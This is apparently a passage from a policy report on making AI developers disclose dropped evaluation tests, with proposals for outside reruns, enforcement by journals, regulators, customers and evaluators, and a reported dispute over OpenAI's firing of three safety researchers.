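Once the item-level results exist, a computer can produce the table in seconds. Agreeing on which rules are reasonable is harder. A developer could make the result look stable by leaving out an unfavourable rule or adding many that differ only slightly. Anthropic varied one cutoff over its whole range in its check for memorised coding tasks, but none of the system cards described so far shows results with all its exclusion rules varied together.

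### Dropped tests and outside reruns

Each system card could end with a list of the tests in the previous card that are missing from the new one. For each test, the developer would state whether it ran the test, what the last score was and why it dropped the result. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave reasons for only some of the tests it dropped.

The list would take very little work to compile. A developer could evade it by renaming a test or by reporting only the average of several tests. The list also can't include tests that the developer has never published. A reviewer could ask developers to list renamed and merged tests as well, and could check the register for tests that never appeared in a system card.

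An outsider has to rerun part of the test to confirm that the reported answers are real, because none of these documents proves it. The outsider should choose requests at random from the full list of 400, since a sample from the 360 counted requests would miss any that the developer had removed. A random sample of 50 would include at least one of the ten silently dropped requests about 74% of the time, and a sample of 100 about 95% of the time.

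The outsider also needs the same version of the model and the same settings. These are easiest to get for public models, like the ones Epoch AI retested. If a version has no safeguards, the developer may refuse to let anyone use it outside its building. Repeating a long task can also cost hundreds of dollars.

A developer could agree to a rerun but give the tester too little time or an easier version of the model. Apollo Research, for example, had three days with GPT-6 Astra, which was too short to reach firm conclusions. A tester can protect itself by publishing what it asked for and what it received.

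### Who could insist on them

Journals and conferences have the simplest means of enforcement, because they can reject a paper. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that they at least ask authors whether they preregistered a study and, if not, why not. Reviewers should also ask how many configurations the authors tried and whether they planned their extra checks in advance. If a study was not preregistered, reviewers should expect a full account of what the authors tried and treat the results as preliminary.

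Journals do not review system cards, so these rules would apply only to the papers that companies choose to submit. COMPare also gives reason to doubt that journals would apply them strictly. One of the five journals it studied said readers could compare an article with the trial's protocol themselves, although this took the COMPare team one to seven hours per trial. Another said it would not normally consider letters that simply pointed out unreported secondary outcomes.

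Regulators can be more effective when a company needs something from them. The FDA obtained the unfavourable antidepressant trials because companies could not sell their drugs without its approval. AI developers generally need no such approval to release a model, so an AI regulator has to rely on fines and formal demands for documents. It could still follow the FDA's practice of publishing its reviews. The unfavourable antidepressant results remained hidden from most doctors for years even though the FDA had them. Turner's team got the reviews of the eight older drugs from colleagues who had obtained them through freedom-of-information requests.

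Large customers, unlike people who pay a monthly subscription, can negotiate demands into a contract. A bank that plans to spend millions on a coding model could ask for item-level results and a rerun on 50 tasks the bank chooses. But even large customers have more reason to ask about coding scores than about tests of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, because most of the harm from a pathogen would fall on other people.

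Evaluators whom a developer hires or invites can see unreleased models and confidential results, so they are best placed to check a register. They also depend on the developer for access, and might not be invited back after a critical report. A contract agreed before anyone sees a result could reduce this pressure by setting the length of the test, the model versions available and the evaluators' right to publish. An evaluator paid by several companies or by a government would have less to fear from any one company.

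### People who report omissions

An employee may be the only person who knows that a test is missing from a register. California's law protects some employees who report violations. But a company can leave out many benchmark results without breaking any law, and an employee who reports one of these omissions may have no protection.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be for outsiders to judge such cases. On October 9, 2026, the company said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that an investigation had found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further detail about what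 the three had done.

The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, an independent evaluator the company had brought in to investigate the security incident involving Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

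Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can apply a real rule more strictly to people who cause it trouble. To judge the dispute, outsiders would need to see the policies, the messages and how OpenAI had treated similar cases. Neither account includes a claim that OpenAI left a test result out of a report.

The case still matters for checking what companies omit, because evaluators learn a great deal from talking to staff. The three researchers said they feared that what the company said about their dismissal had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. Before an evaluation starts, the developer and evaluator could agree in writing on what employees may share, and name someone outside the company's management whom employees can tell about missing results.
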